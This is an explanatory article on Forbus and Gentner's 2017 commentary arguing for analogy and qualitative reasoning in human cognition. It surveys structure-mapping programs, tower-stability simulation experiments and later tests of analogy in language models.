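# Forbus and Gentner's 2017 commentary on "Building machines that learn and think like people"

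## Before the commentary: Lake et al.'s proposal and the theory of structure mapping

"Evidence from machines that learn and think like people" is a short commentary by the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and the psychologist Dedre Gentner, both of Northwestern University. It appeared in 2017 in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, a journal that prints a major article, called the target article, together with 20 to 40 replies from other specialists and a closing response from its authors. Cambridge University Press' current instructions, *Preparing your materials*, allow up to 14,000 words for a target article and 1,000 for a commentary, so a commentator can make claims and point to evidence but has little room to argue.

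"Building machines that learn and think like people", by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, drew 27 commentaries. In theirs, Forbus and Gentner agreed with Lake et al. that human thought needs relational representations, which describe entities and the relations between them, including relations between relations, such as "A causes B". They also claimed that analogical comparison is central to human cognition, and that people understand the physical world through qualitative representations ("more heat, faster boiling") rather than quantitative simulations.

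### Pattern recognition and model building

By 2016 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large bodies of data, had brought machines close to human performance at recognizing objects and playing some video games. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a preprint of the target article, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) asked whether such machines get their results the way people do. They contrasted two views of learning. One treats learning as finding patterns in data, and the mind's main work as recognizing and classifying things. The other, which they hold, treats learning as building models of the world, which people can use to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. A system can predict very well without having such a model.

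Lake et al. were less hostile to neural networks than this contrast suggests. They expected later networks to acquire the abilities they found missing, by design or by learning, and proposed a list of those abilities, which they called ingredients.

Two of the ingredients, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, are present early in childhood. By two months, infants expect objects to persist, hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another. Lake et al. favored the hypothesis that people reason about physical events through mental simulation, running an approximate, probabilistic model like a video game's physics engine. Intuitive psychology is an understanding of other people's goals and beliefs. If one figure heads for a box and another blocks its way, most observers will say that the second figure is hindering the first. But if the box holds something harmful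 that the first figure does not know about, the second figure is protecting the first. A model of what each figure wants and believes can account for all such variations, while an approach based on visible cues would need a separate rule for each.

The remaining ingredients concern learning. Causality means explaining observations by working out what produced them. Compositionality means making new ideas out of parts already known. Learning-to-learn means using earlier knowledge to draw richer conclusions from very few new examples. Lake and colleagues also wanted all this to run at the speed of human perception, and they suggested using neural networks to achieve it. A network could learn to predict the results of slow reasoning with a model and so skip the intermediate steps.

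### Characters and Frostbite

Lake et al. drew the figures for their argument from two challenge problems. One of these, the Characters Challenge, concerns handwriting. The standard test at the time supplied 6,000 images of each digit, and the best networks trained on them had an error rate of 0.2 percent, close to human accuracy. But a person can learn an unfamiliar character from one example, then recognize other people's versions of it, write new versions, divide it into strokes, and invent more characters in the same style. Lake and two co-workers had built a program that could do some of this by searching for a procedure of pen strokes likely to have produced the example. They conceded that people know a far richer set of relations between strokes than the program did.

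Frostbite is an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping onto moving ice floes, avoids animals, and must reach the finished igloo before time runs out. The machine player, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), takes in the pixels of the screen and adjusts its actions to raise the score. It matched or beat people on 29 of 49 Atari games, but it did badly at Frostbite, where points depend on planning several steps ahead. A professional gamer with about two hours of practice averaged 4,335 points. The DQN had 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as much, and scored less than a tenth of the gamer's average.

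Improved versions of the DQN reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score. (The journal version gives 172 percent instead of 96, based on a less robust way of testing.) They still learned slowly. The version that reached 83 percent was below 3.5 percent after two hours, not much better than random play, and at 46 percent after 231 hours. Ullman and Tenenbaum each watched about two minutes of expert play on video, then scored 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal test of two people who knew exactly what they were trying to show, and it compares their single sessions with the professional's average over 30. But the difference in hours is so large that these weaknesses don't matter much.

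A reviewer raised a better objection, that the DQN starts from nothing while a person comes to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, animals and other games, so the two are solving different problems. Lake et al. agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and we need to explain what they bring with them and in what form. They also listed new goals for the same game, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, and touching every floe exactly once. A person can switch to any of these on request, whereas the DQN would have needed retraining.

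The scores belong to the machines of 2015 and 2016. The agent in *Agent57* (2020) averaged 541,281 points at Frostbite, about 125 times the human figure. Agents have been slower to match people's speed of learning. A common benchmark now limits an agent to 100,000 steps of practice, or 1.85 hours of play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports scores between 221 and 1,476 under that limit for eight agents that learn a predictive model of the game as they play, so learning a model is not enough by itself to match a person. The best Frostbite average in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) is 2,419, a little over half the human score, though results varied very widely between runs. For agents that begin with no knowledge, the gap with people after about two hours of play has shrunk from a factor of about thirty to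 a factor of about two.

Lake and colleagues did not include analogy among their ingredients, but they referred to it indirectly when they wrote that learners start with intuitive physics and psychology and go on to build "analogous causally structured intuitive theories" of other domains. Gentner's work addresses how a person gets from one such theory to an analogous one.

### Structure mapping

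Under the definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), two situations are analogous when their parts stand in the same relations to one another, whether or not the parts themselves are alike. Gentner and Forbus (2025) take an example from the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. She objected to the court's 2013 decision against parts of the Voting Rights Act by comparing it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. An umbrella and a statute are not alike, but the two situations share a pattern in which a protection works, the harm stops, and someone takes the absence of harm as a reason to drop the protection.

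Gentner's 1983 theory, structure mapping, is an account of how people find such patterns. It holds that they line up two descriptions by their shared relations, which determine which objects correspond. The better-known description is called the base, and conclusions carry over from it to the other. In "Fido chased Fluffy; likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky," the two chasings correspond. Under the rule of parallel connectivity, when two statements correspond, the things filling the same roles in them must correspond too, so Fido goes with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. One-to-one correspondence allows each element only one partner, so Fluffy in the first statement cannot also go with Fluffy in the second, although as objects they match perfectly.

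These two rules often allow several alignments. According to the theory's third principle, systematicity, people prefer an alignment whose matching relations are connected by higher-order relations, such as causal or mathematical ones, to a set of isolated matches. Systematicity also determines what people infer about one situation from the other. If Fluffy hid because Fido raced after her, then perhaps Squeaky hid too. Gentner calls such a conclusion a candidate inference, because it may turn out false.

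The relations need not start out identical. "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" can correspond once both count as pursuing. The matching also doesn't need a goal to guide it. In a rival account from 1985, the psychologist Keith Holyoak defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal and proposed that the goal guides the mapping. For Gentner and Forbus, alignment comes first and the goal comes in later, when a separate step checks whether the resulting conclusions are true and useful.

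### Water flow and heat flow in SME

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a 1986 program that does structure mapping. Its standard demonstration explains heat flow by comparing it with water flow. The program receives two descriptions, given here in English instead of its own notation.

| Water flow (the base) | Heat flow |
|---|---|
| Pressure is greater in the beaker than in the vial | Temperature is greater in the coffee than in the ice cube |
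| The beaker's diameter is greater than the vial's | |
| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through a pipe | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through a metal bar |
| The pressure difference causes the flow | |
| The water is a liquid | The coffee is a liquid |

In the first stage, SME pairs every statement with every statement of the same kind on the other side of the analogy, along with the things those statements mention, without requiring the pairings to be consistent. It pairs the temperature difference with both the pressure difference and the diameter difference. It pairs water with heat, because each is the thing that flows, and also with coffee, because each is a liquid.

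The second stage gathers these local matches into clusters, called kernels, that satisfy the one-to-one rule and parallel connectivity. SME then scores each kernel by how many statements it contains and how deeply they nest, so a deep kernel scores higher than a shallow one of the same size. Gentner and Forbus show three kernels with scores of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0004. The highest-scoring kernel matches pressure with temperature and water flow with heat flow. Matching diameter with temperature would also be consistent, but the difference in diameter causes nothing in the base, so that match cannot be part of a larger causal match.

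In the third stage, SME starts from the best kernel and adds any others that do not contradict it. Here none can be added. Diameter cannot match temperature because pressure already does, and water cannot match coffee because it already matches heat. SME then searches the base for statements that belong to the matched system but have no counterpart in the target. It finds one, the statement that the pressure difference causes the flow, and carries it over to the target as the candidate inference that the temperature difference causes heat to flow.

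This inference happens to be true, but SME can't check it, so another process has to. SME also needs descriptions of both situations in terms of differences and flows before it can align them. In the early work, researchers mostly wrote these descriptions by hand, which is a worry if the aim is to explain how people see the analogy in the first place. Gentner and Forbus say that for the past two decades other programs, working from language, images or reasoning, have mostly supplied the descriptions.

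The computation needed to find the best possible alignment also generally grows exponentially with the size of the descriptions. SME avoids this by taking the best kernel first, though the finished mapping is not guaranteed to be the best one available. Its running time grows only a little faster than the square of the problem's size.

### Should deeper relations count for more?

Systematicity combines two easily confused preferences, one for large connected systems of relations and one for higher-order relations. In *SMTB* (September 2026), Weitekamp and MacLellan keep the first and drop the second. They were building simulated students that learn from tutoring software, and found that SME's preference for higher-order relations ruled out mappings they needed.

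They object partly that depth can be an artifact of notation. A statement counts as higher-order when it contains other statements, so "Fred's father is Pops" ranks no higher than "Fred's parent is Pops", although the second follows from the first. Many systems represent all their knowledge in flat statements like these, which reduces SME's kernels to single matches, leaving SME no basis for choosing among them. When relations form a circle, it is also unclear which is higher.

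In their most telling case, a student sees the line 4x + 1 = 3² followed by 4x + 1 = 9 and has to work out what changed. The useful mapping pairs the two equations as wholes, which shows that the left sides are identical and that the only change is from 3² to 9 on the right. SME cannot produce this mapping because a kernel must match at every level, and the 3 and the 2 in 3² have no partners in the second line. SME therefore matches the left sides and discards the rest.

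Weitekamp and MacLellan's program, Structure-Mapping with Tight Bounds (SMTB), pairs one element at a time. Before each choice, it estimates how much matching structure a pair could still support, leaving out combinations that the one-to-one rule would forbid. On 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier SME research, SMTB was 5 to 15 times faster than the current version of SME. The two programs found mappings of nearly equal quality on pairs with fewer than 64 elements. On pairs with more than 128, SMTB's mappings scored 1.8 times as high as SME's by SMTB's measure and 1.52 times as high by SME's measure, which rewards depth. Most of the gain came from physics problems. On the small visual puzzles that make up most of the collection, SMTB scored about 1 to 3 percent lower than SME by SME's measure when pairings that SME forbids were excluded.

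The speed and the scores are evidence against SME's search method more than against systematicity. If another program scores higher on SME's own scale, then SME's shortcut was missing good mappings in large problems, and one could keep the scale and change the search. The results do show that a program can find deep mappings without any special reward for depth, since deep structures tend to be large and well connected anyway. The algebra case is a stronger objection, because requiring a complete match excludes the right answer. Neither result settles what people do, and Weitekamp and MacLellan leave that to experiments that could separate a preference for higher-order relations from a preference for large connected systems, which occur together in most materials.

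### The programs built around SME

SME compares two descriptions it is given, but people also have to remember the right case, learn from a series of cases, and see the relations in a scene. Gentner and Forbus describe other programs for these tasks. MAC/FAC (short for "many are called but few are chosen") models retrieval by using a quick, crude comparison to pick a few candidates from memory and then SME to choose among them. SAGE models generalization by using SME to compare examples as they arrive and combining similar ones into a schema with probabilities attached. CogSketch turns drawings and images into descriptions of shapes and of relations such as "above", "touching" and "inside", which SME can compare. Companion, Forbus's cognitive architecture, combines SME, MAC/FAC and SAGE with qualitative reasoning and language understanding.

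## The claim that analogy is central, and the evidence for it

Forbus and Gentner agreed with Lake et al. that human thought depends on relational representations, so a theory has to explain how people acquire and use them. Lake et al. had answered that people build models that could have produced what they observe. Forbus and Gentner's answer was analogy. In their view, people acquire much of their relational knowledge by comparing cases and noticing their shared structure, and they use it by carrying inferences from a familiar case to a new one.

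Forbus and Gentner cite evidence from scientists, children and everyday reasoning. Physicists who face an unfamiliar problem bring up analogous systems without prompting, and biology laboratories that often use analogies tend to be successful. Analogies also help children learn science and mathematics. In one cited study, comparing two things helped children see a relational pattern they had missed in each one alone. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) point out in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models* that people can even draw analogical inferences without being aware of it.

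Few people dispute that analogy is common and useful, but that doesn't show it is central, because people who reason by building models could also get ideas for those models from analogies. An experiment on metaphors gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. When people had to judge sentences within half a second, they found reversed metaphors such as "Some bulldozers are salesmen" as comprehensible as the normal versions, although they rejected scrambled sentences. When they had 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the normal direction. This would be expected if people first align the two things, which works equally well in either direction, and only then carry inferences from one to the other.

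Most of the commentary's argument, however, rests on computer programs that use analogy.

### Raven's matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test made up of picture puzzles. In the harder sections, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, works out how the images change along the rows, and picks the missing image from eight candidates. Scores on it predict scores on verbal and mathematical tests unusually well. In *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, Lovett and Forbus (2017) propose that this is because the test measures skill at analogy. They built a program from CogSketch and SME to try out the idea.

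SME compares CogSketch's descriptions of neighboring images in a row, and the program records the differences, such as a shape getting longer. It then compares the changes in the top row with those in the middle row, keeps what they have in common, and applies the result to the bottom row to construct the missing image. If this fails, it tries the candidate answers in turn. When two images fail to align, the program redescribes them, for instance by regrouping their parts into different objects.

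The program solved 56 of 60 problems on the standard version of the test, which puts it in the 75th percentile of American adults by 1993 norms. Forty Northwestern students took the three harder sections, and their average corresponds to 54 out of 60, or the 61st percentile. The norms were already old and scores on this test rise over time, so it is safer to say only that the program did about as well as an ordinary adult.

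In their 2025 article, Gentner and Forbus put the program itself in the 61st percentile and cite the 2017 paper, but that figure is the students'. In a footnote to the number, they explain that SME, unlike a language model, could not have picked up the answers from the web. They mention no new score or norms there, so the lower percentile looks like a slip.

The program took an adapted version of the test. Lovett and Forbus redrew the problems, replaced the dashed lines in one of them with gray ones because CogSketch could not recognize dashes, and divided every image into separate objects by hand. The program could then regroup or split these objects. But deciding what counts as an object is part of the difficulty, and their own analysis found that problems requiring complex regrouping are much harder for people. Still, CogSketch works out everything after the division into objects, whereas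 an influential model from 1990 needed complete symbolic descriptions written by hand.

The program's errors are better evidence than its score. All four problems it missed were among the five hardest for the students. Two of them require a search through unusual features, such as the number of edges in a shape, and another requires arithmetic on the number of loops. Lovett and Forbus also disabled parts of the program one at a time, noted which problems it could no longer solve, and combined this with a measure of memory load to predict how hard each problem is for people. On 31 problems, four factors explained 67 percent of the variation in difficulty. This suggests that the steps the program needs also take effort for people. The figure slightly overstates the support for the theory, since an earlier version of the analysis explained 48 percent and Lovett and Forbus improved it by exchanging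 factors. Memory load would also make problems harder under many other theories.

### Judging whether facts are plausible

In *Learning Plausible Inferences from Semantic Web Knowledge by Combining Analogical Generalization*, Liang and Forbus (2015) applied analogy to a standard machine learning task. The program had to tell true database statements, such as "Obama, nationality, USA", from corrupted ones, such as "Obama, nationality, Kenya". The statements came from Freebase, a collection of facts about the world, and WordNet, a database of relations between words.

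To judge whether a statement is true, the program searches the database for chains of facts that connect the two things the statement mentions. A chain might run from a person to his birthplace, then to other people born there, then to their nationality. These facts make up a case. SAGE merges the cases for true statements into a generalization and adds the cases for false ones, so that facts can count for or against a conclusion. SME compares each new case with the generalization and returns a similarity score *s* that weights each fact separately. The program turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

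| System | WordNet, % correct | Freebase, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Forbus's program | 75.3 | 85.3 |
| TransH | 78.8 | 83.3 |
| Neural Tensor Network | 70.4 | 87.1 |
| Bilinear Model | 73.8 | 84.3 |
| Single Layer Model | 69.9 | 85.3 |

The analogy program came second on WordNet and tied for second on Freebase, and no competing program beat it on both. The others all represent people, places and words as lists of numbers.

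Forbus and Gentner stressed that the program did this with orders of magnitude fewer training examples. It learned from 10 true and 10 corrupted statements for each kind of relation, or 260 for Freebase, while the competing systems trained on all 316,232 true statements and corrupted versions of them. But the program built its cases by searching the same 316,232 statements, and used the small set of examples only to learn which facts matter. It also used several thousand more labeled statements to determine when to stop training and where to set the cutoff between true and false.

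The program can explain its answers by listing the chains with the most weight. It inferred that King Taufa'ahau Tupou IV was ethnically Tongan because his parent and another person of the same nationality were. Liang and Forbus wrote the English versions by hand, but the program produced the chains, and the rival methods produced nothing comparable. The explanations also let a reader see when the reasoning is weak, as when the program assigned the writer Vuk Karadžić to the Serbian Orthodox Church because several other Serbs belonged to it.

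The experiment doesn't test systematicity, the most distinctive part of structure mapping. Systematicity is a preference for matches that include higher-order relations, which link other statements, but each statement in these databases links two things, never other statements. The results show that matching relational structure can compete with methods based on lists of numbers, but they don't bear on whether people prefer connected causal systems.

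### Carrying a strategy from one game to another

Lake et al. had objected that a network learns each game from scratch. Hinrichs and Forbus (2011), in *Transfer Learning through Analogy in Games*, had already tested whether a program could use analogy to apply its experience of one game to another. They used three families of simple grid games. In Escape, the player builds bridges and rafts to reach an exit. In Wargame, a soldier has to find weapons and shoot his way out of a maze. In Micro-Rogue, a hero gets past monsters to fetch an amulet.

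The program reads the rules of a game, works out which terms stand for actions, quantities and places, and runs experiments to learn what the actions do. It has up to ten attempts to find a plan for winning. Given a second game, it uses SME to align the two games and carries the plan over as candidate inferences, which it drops if they fail.

The main difficulty was that the two games shared no game-specific terms. Hinrichs and Forbus dealt with this partly by having SME compare the properties of the terms themselves. Reading a scroll in one game can then correspond to drinking a potion in another, since both actions affect the hero's health.

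An outside evaluator designed the test and withheld the final games until the program was frozen. The program learned each new game twice, once with earlier experience of a related game and once without. The score was the difference in area between the two learning curves, as a percentage of the total area of the graph, so a positive score meant the experience helped. The average over 34 scenarios was 27.38%.

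Experience helped much less when the two games came from different families. Hinrichs and Forbus attribute this to the source games, which were harder to learn in this condition. The program mastered only one of the eight, so it had nothing to transfer from the other seven. That explanation is reasonable, but the analogies were also less accurate. The two methods for matching unlike terms were right 75 and 59 percent of the time over all pairs of games, but only 24 and 42 percent of the time for games from different families. The experimenters also supplied the relevant earlier game, so the program didn't have to remember it, which people find much harder than mapping.

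The three programs show that analogy over relational descriptions is enough for quite different tasks. None of the experiments compares analogy with the model building that Lake et al. proposed. Only the Raven's study compares the program's difficulties with people's, so it gives the most support to a claim about human cognition.

### Ten to a hundred relations per example

Forbus and Gentner also used their simulations to argue against neural networks, which store information as patterns of numbers across many units, called distributed representations. They wrote that simulating people on such tasks takes 10 to 100 relations per example, while the distributed representations of the time had difficulty with even one or two.

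The larger range is based on the average description sizes that Forbus and colleagues report for five sets of SME experiments. Geometric analogies had 16 relations per description, odd-one-out puzzles had 20, moral dilemmas had 31, physics problems had 87 and thermodynamics problems had 89. These averages depend on how CogSketch and the other Northwestern programs describe things. A different program might need fewer or more relations to simulate the same people.

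Forbus and colleagues give no figure for the "one or two". They argue from the number of different relations a system must know. The knowledge base they use has 23,550 relations that link two things, and the best attempts to learn relations as patterns of numbers had covered less than a tenth as many. This differs from the number of relations in a single example, since a system could know only a dozen kinds of relation and still have to handle a hundred instances at once. They also argue that networks process nested statements by scanning them in order, which seems too slow to explain how people can understand a one-sentence metaphor within 1.5 seconds. The "one or two" may reflect tasks like the plausibility task, where each item is a single relation between two things.

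### Analogy in language models

Language models soon made that half of the argument out of date. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem without training it on them. It matched or beat college students on several kinds, and the psychologists concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. One kind was a version of Raven's matrices that used digits instead of pictures. These matrices can combine three rules across nine cells, which is more than one or two relations.

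Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the work and then altered the problems in ways that should not matter to anyone who understands the analogy. On the original digit matrices, GPT-4 was right 81 percent of the time and people 72 percent. When the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right, GPT-4 fell to 48 percent and people scored 77. GPT-4 could identify where the empty cell was, so it had not misread the format. Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols barely changed GPT-4's accuracy or people's. GPT-4 was therefore not relying on familiar digits, but it may have been relying on continuing a sequence from its end.

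Lewis and Mitchell found that models had a similar weakness on letter puzzles. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, most people say that *ijkl* becomes *ijkm*. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and showed the new order to both people and models. On the simplest problems, people did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while the models did much worse. On the hardest problems, both did badly with every alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that results with altered alphabets support their original conclusion.

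The story problems come from Gentner's own research and test for causal structure directly. In one, a mule suspects some pears are rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl suspects some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the decoy, the same girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when the matching story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. The order did not affect people's choices in this way.

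Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked for immediate answers, and left out models trained to reason step by step. A review of analogy models, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), relies on the same three models for its results on altered alphabets. These failures may therefore not apply to current systems.

Newer models do much better on matrices, even when they have to read them from images. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, gave 21 models puzzles made from abstract shapes and from real objects. For the matrix puzzles, the percentages correct were:

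| | Abstract shapes | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1 to 85.1 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1 | 86.3 |
| Average of 17 older or smaller models | 28.9 | 46.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's range covers two settings for how long it reasons. Each human figure is based on 60 answers, so the gap between 85 and 88 percent could easily be chance. People divided the images into objects for Lovett and Forbus's program, but not for these models. Some, but not all, of the models' errors come from misreading the images. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked models to describe real-object puzzles before solving them, the strongest ones still got 9 to 12 percent wrong after a correct description.

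Accuracy alone can't show whether a model solves analogies the way people do. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) uses the digit matrices to explain that a proper comparison would check whether accuracy, response times and patterns of error change with the complexity of the problem as they do in people. Lovett and Forbus did much of this comparison for their program. The newer models' known errors don't look very human. On abstract puzzles, Claude Opus 5 was right 77 percent of the time when it had to rotate figures and 28 percent when it had to complete sequences, while people scored 93 percent on both.

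In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined the internal components that language models use to continue patterns such as ABA when arbitrary words stand in for the letters. Components in the early layers converted the words into something like variables, based on which words matched. Those in the middle layers predicted the next variable, and later ones retrieved the word it stood for. If this is right, a distributed representation can carry relations between abstract symbols, and Forbus and Gentner's contrast between relational and distributed representations is less sharp than it seemed in 2017. The finding also gives some support to their view that relational structure is indispensable, since the networks seem to have developed a form of it through training.

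A pattern like ABA is still much simpler than the causal systems that structure mapping is about. Gentner's theory is meant to cover comparisons between very different things, such as an umbrella and a statute. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark from October, notes that systematic tests of such distant analogies between real-world concepts remain limited.

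## The claim that people reason about the physical world qualitatively

Forbus and Gentner's second claim is that people mostly know which physical quantities are greater than others and whether an increase in one quantity raises or lowers another, and that this knowledge is enough for everyday reasoning. Much of the evidence for the rival hypothesis, mental simulation, came from experiments with towers of blocks.

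### Predicting whether a tower will fall

A video game's physics engine computes how objects move by repeatedly applying a few rules of mechanics, advancing the scene by a small step each time. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people judge physical scenes with a rough mental version of such an engine. A person looking at a tower cannot see exactly where every block is, or rule out a slight bump. Their model therefore shifts the blocks a little at random, adds a small random force, runs the physics engine and calculates the proportion of blocks that fall. It repeats this with new random shifts and forces and averages the results.

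In the first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the random errors, the model's correlation with people was only 0.64. One finely balanced tower would have stood, but both people and the model rated it among the least stable. The model did so because almost any small shift of the blocks makes that tower fall.

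Battaglia and colleagues chose the size of the random errors to fit these ratings, so the 0.92 somewhat overstates how well the model predicts people's judgments. But they kept the same settings when they asked ten people which way such towers would fall, and the average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89 percent of the towers. The model also did well with blocks of different weights (a correlation of 0.80) and with tables bumped hard enough to knock blocks off (0.86 to 0.89), although the bumps required larger forces in the model. Versions that ignored the weights or the obstacles on the table did clearly worse.

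People might instead have relied on visible features, such as the height of the tower. Combinations of these features predicted the ratings less well than the model in every experiment. Battaglia and colleagues did not test a program that reasons qualitatively, for instance about which blocks overhang their supports. They had set such programs aside as better suited to "high-level symbolic reasoning and problem solving." The experiments are therefore good evidence that people don't rely on simple visual cues, but much weaker evidence against Forbus and Gentner's view.

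### Boiling water without numbers

In the commentary's example of boiling water, people know the direction of the effect, though few of them could write down an equation for it. Forbus's qualitative process theory, from 1984, is a notation for this kind of knowledge. It records which of two quantities is greater, and whether an increase in one quantity pushes another up or down. For a pot on a stove, the relevant knowledge is roughly this:

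1. The burner is hotter than the water, so heat flows from the burner to the water.
2. The greater the difference in temperature, the faster the heat flows.
3. The flow raises the water's temperature until it reaches the boiling point.
4. From then on the flow turns water into steam, and a faster flow makes more steam.

If someone turns up the burner, the temperature difference grows, so heat flows faster. The water reaches the boiling point sooner and then boils faster. Each step uses only a direction of change or an ordering, and the conclusion holds for any pot and burner that fit the description.

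Now suppose that someone turns up the burner and also adds water. The extra heat makes the pot warm up faster, and the extra water makes it warm up more slowly. Without knowing which effect is larger, one can't tell whether the pot will boil sooner, later or at the same time as before. A numerical simulation would give a definite answer for a particular pot, but only after someone had supplied or guessed the amounts of heat and water.

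In *Qualitative mental models* (1997), Forbus and Gentner count this openness as an advantage, since people can often imagine several outcomes too. The drawback is that the possibilities multiply quickly. Five separate questions of this kind, each with three possible answers, give 243 combinations. The qualitative simulators of the time often produced huge numbers of possible behaviors for quite simple situations, and drew distinctions that people never mention when describing them. Forbus and Gentner concluded that these programs, as they stood, were poor models of human thought.

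### Spilled coffee

The 1997 paper tries to explain why people feel they can "run" a situation in their heads. Its argument against detailed simulation uses the example of someone knocking a half-full cup of coffee off a table. We can describe the stain on the rug afterwards, but we can't predict its shape. An accurate prediction would require computational fluid dynamics, which Forbus and Gentner think people are very unlikely to do mentally.

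That is a good argument against exact simulation, but *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* proposes only approximate simulation. Such a simulation would predict only roughly where the coffee will go and how far it will spread, and people can do that much. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) extended the approach to liquids, which Battaglia and colleagues' original physics engine did not handle.

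Forbus and Gentner did not think that qualitative simulation from general laws was enough either, because much of what people know is more concrete. Someone may know that coffee cups overflow if you keep pouring, whatever the liquid, without having a general theory of containers. Memory alone is also not enough, since people do apply general principles to new cases. Forbus and Gentner therefore proposed that people combine the two. A person first recalls similar events and carries over what happened as candidate inferences. Any qualitative rules the person has that apply then add possibilities or rule some out. Finally, the person ranks the remaining possibilities by how likely they seem. Someone who has never seen a ceramic cup shatter when filled, for example, may rank that outcome low. Qualitative representations help with the first step, because two spills that differ only in their amounts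 look identical once the amounts are removed.

In their 1997 paper, Forbus and Gentner also assumed that there are no detailed mental simulations, "spatial reasoning aside". This exception narrows the dispute a good deal, because whether a pile of blocks will topple is largely a question about space. They added that they knew of no evidence that people have a facility for quantitative simulation. That was fair at the time, but the tower experiments have since provided some evidence.

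### Six sentences of advice

Forbus and Gentner pick out two results as the hardest for simulation accounts to explain. The first is from *Using Narrative Function to Extract Qualitative Information from Natural Language Texts* (McFate, Forbus and Hinrichs, 2014). They had a Companion play Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which players build cities, research technologies and improve the land. The Companion had already learned a qualitative model of the game from demonstrations. In one condition it also read six sentences of advice, such as "Adding a university in a city increases its science output."

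The program turns that sentence into the qualitative statement that a city's science output depends positively on its having a university. The sentence gives a direction but no amount, so it fits this notation exactly. The notation also helps the program choose between meanings of "adding." Arithmetic would not cause anything in the city, so the program prefers the sense of putting a building there.

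The Companion played ten games of 100 turns in each condition. With the advice, it built libraries and irrigated land, and its science output rose by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.041). Food production also rose, but the increase was just short of significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p < 0.06). McFate and colleagues think irrigation needs more than 100 turns to have its full effect, which is plausible but untested.

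The program does much worse on ordinary text. McFate and colleagues also tested it on nine paragraphs from a popular science book, after breaking up the complex sentences. It correctly extracted 65 of the 144 pieces of qualitative information that human annotators had marked, and produced 23 others that were wrong, incomplete or superfluous.

The game result shows that a direction of change is useful by itself, but it's less clear that this is a problem for simulation. A probabilistic model could treat "increases" as a constraint on an unknown number and sample only positive values. A program from 2011 had already combined text with simulation, using the manual of Civilization II to guide its choice of moves while it simulated possible futures in the game's own engine. McFate and colleagues reply that this program needed massive computation and a board a quarter of the normal size, and that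 people seldom have an accurate simulator for the complex systems they deal with. That is a reasonable point about economies and cities, but it has less force for falling blocks, which people have watched since infancy.

### Ideas of force from comic strips

The second result is about learning. Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *An Integrated Systems Approach to Explanation-Based Conceptual Change*, gave a Companion ten hand-drawn comic strips of things moving, such as a boy pushing a wheelbarrow. The Companion started with no concepts of motion or force. CogSketch turned the drawings into descriptions, and the Companion tried to explain every movement while changing its concepts as little as possible.

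At first the program may assume that things move. When something slows down and stops without hitting anything, this assumption fails. The program then invents a hidden quantity and revises its rule so that a thing moves only while it has some of that quantity. It can learn more by comparing two nearly identical scenes. If a kick sends a small ball further than a large one, the program may infer that size reduces the hidden quantity. This quantity serves as a concept of force, although the program has no equation for it.

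After each strip, the program answered a questionnaire that psychologists had used with students from kindergarten to ninth grade. It had to decide, for example, whether there is a force on a rock and whether a bigger rock has more of it. The youngest students tended to think of force as something inside objects, especially big or heavy ones. Somewhat older students also believed in a force that things acquire by moving, and still older students thought that only this acquired force exists. By ninth grade, most mentioned pushes and pulls, or gravity.

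Friedman and Forbus ran the program ten times with the strips in different orders. In eight runs, the first idea it produced was an internal force that does not depend on size, which the psychologists had not found in any student. They suggest that children may hold this idea before the ages studied. After this first idea, the program produced the students' ideas in much the same order as the students do, as far as pushes and pulls. It did not reach gravity, which many ninth-graders mention and have presumably learned about at school.

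The match is interesting, but the designers had a lot of influence over it. The strips were free of noise, very similar to one another and already divided into stages. Friedman and Forbus also wrote the 20 rules the program uses to revise its ideas, and it tries the simplest revisions first. The order in which its ideas appear must depend partly on these choices, and the experiment does not show how much.

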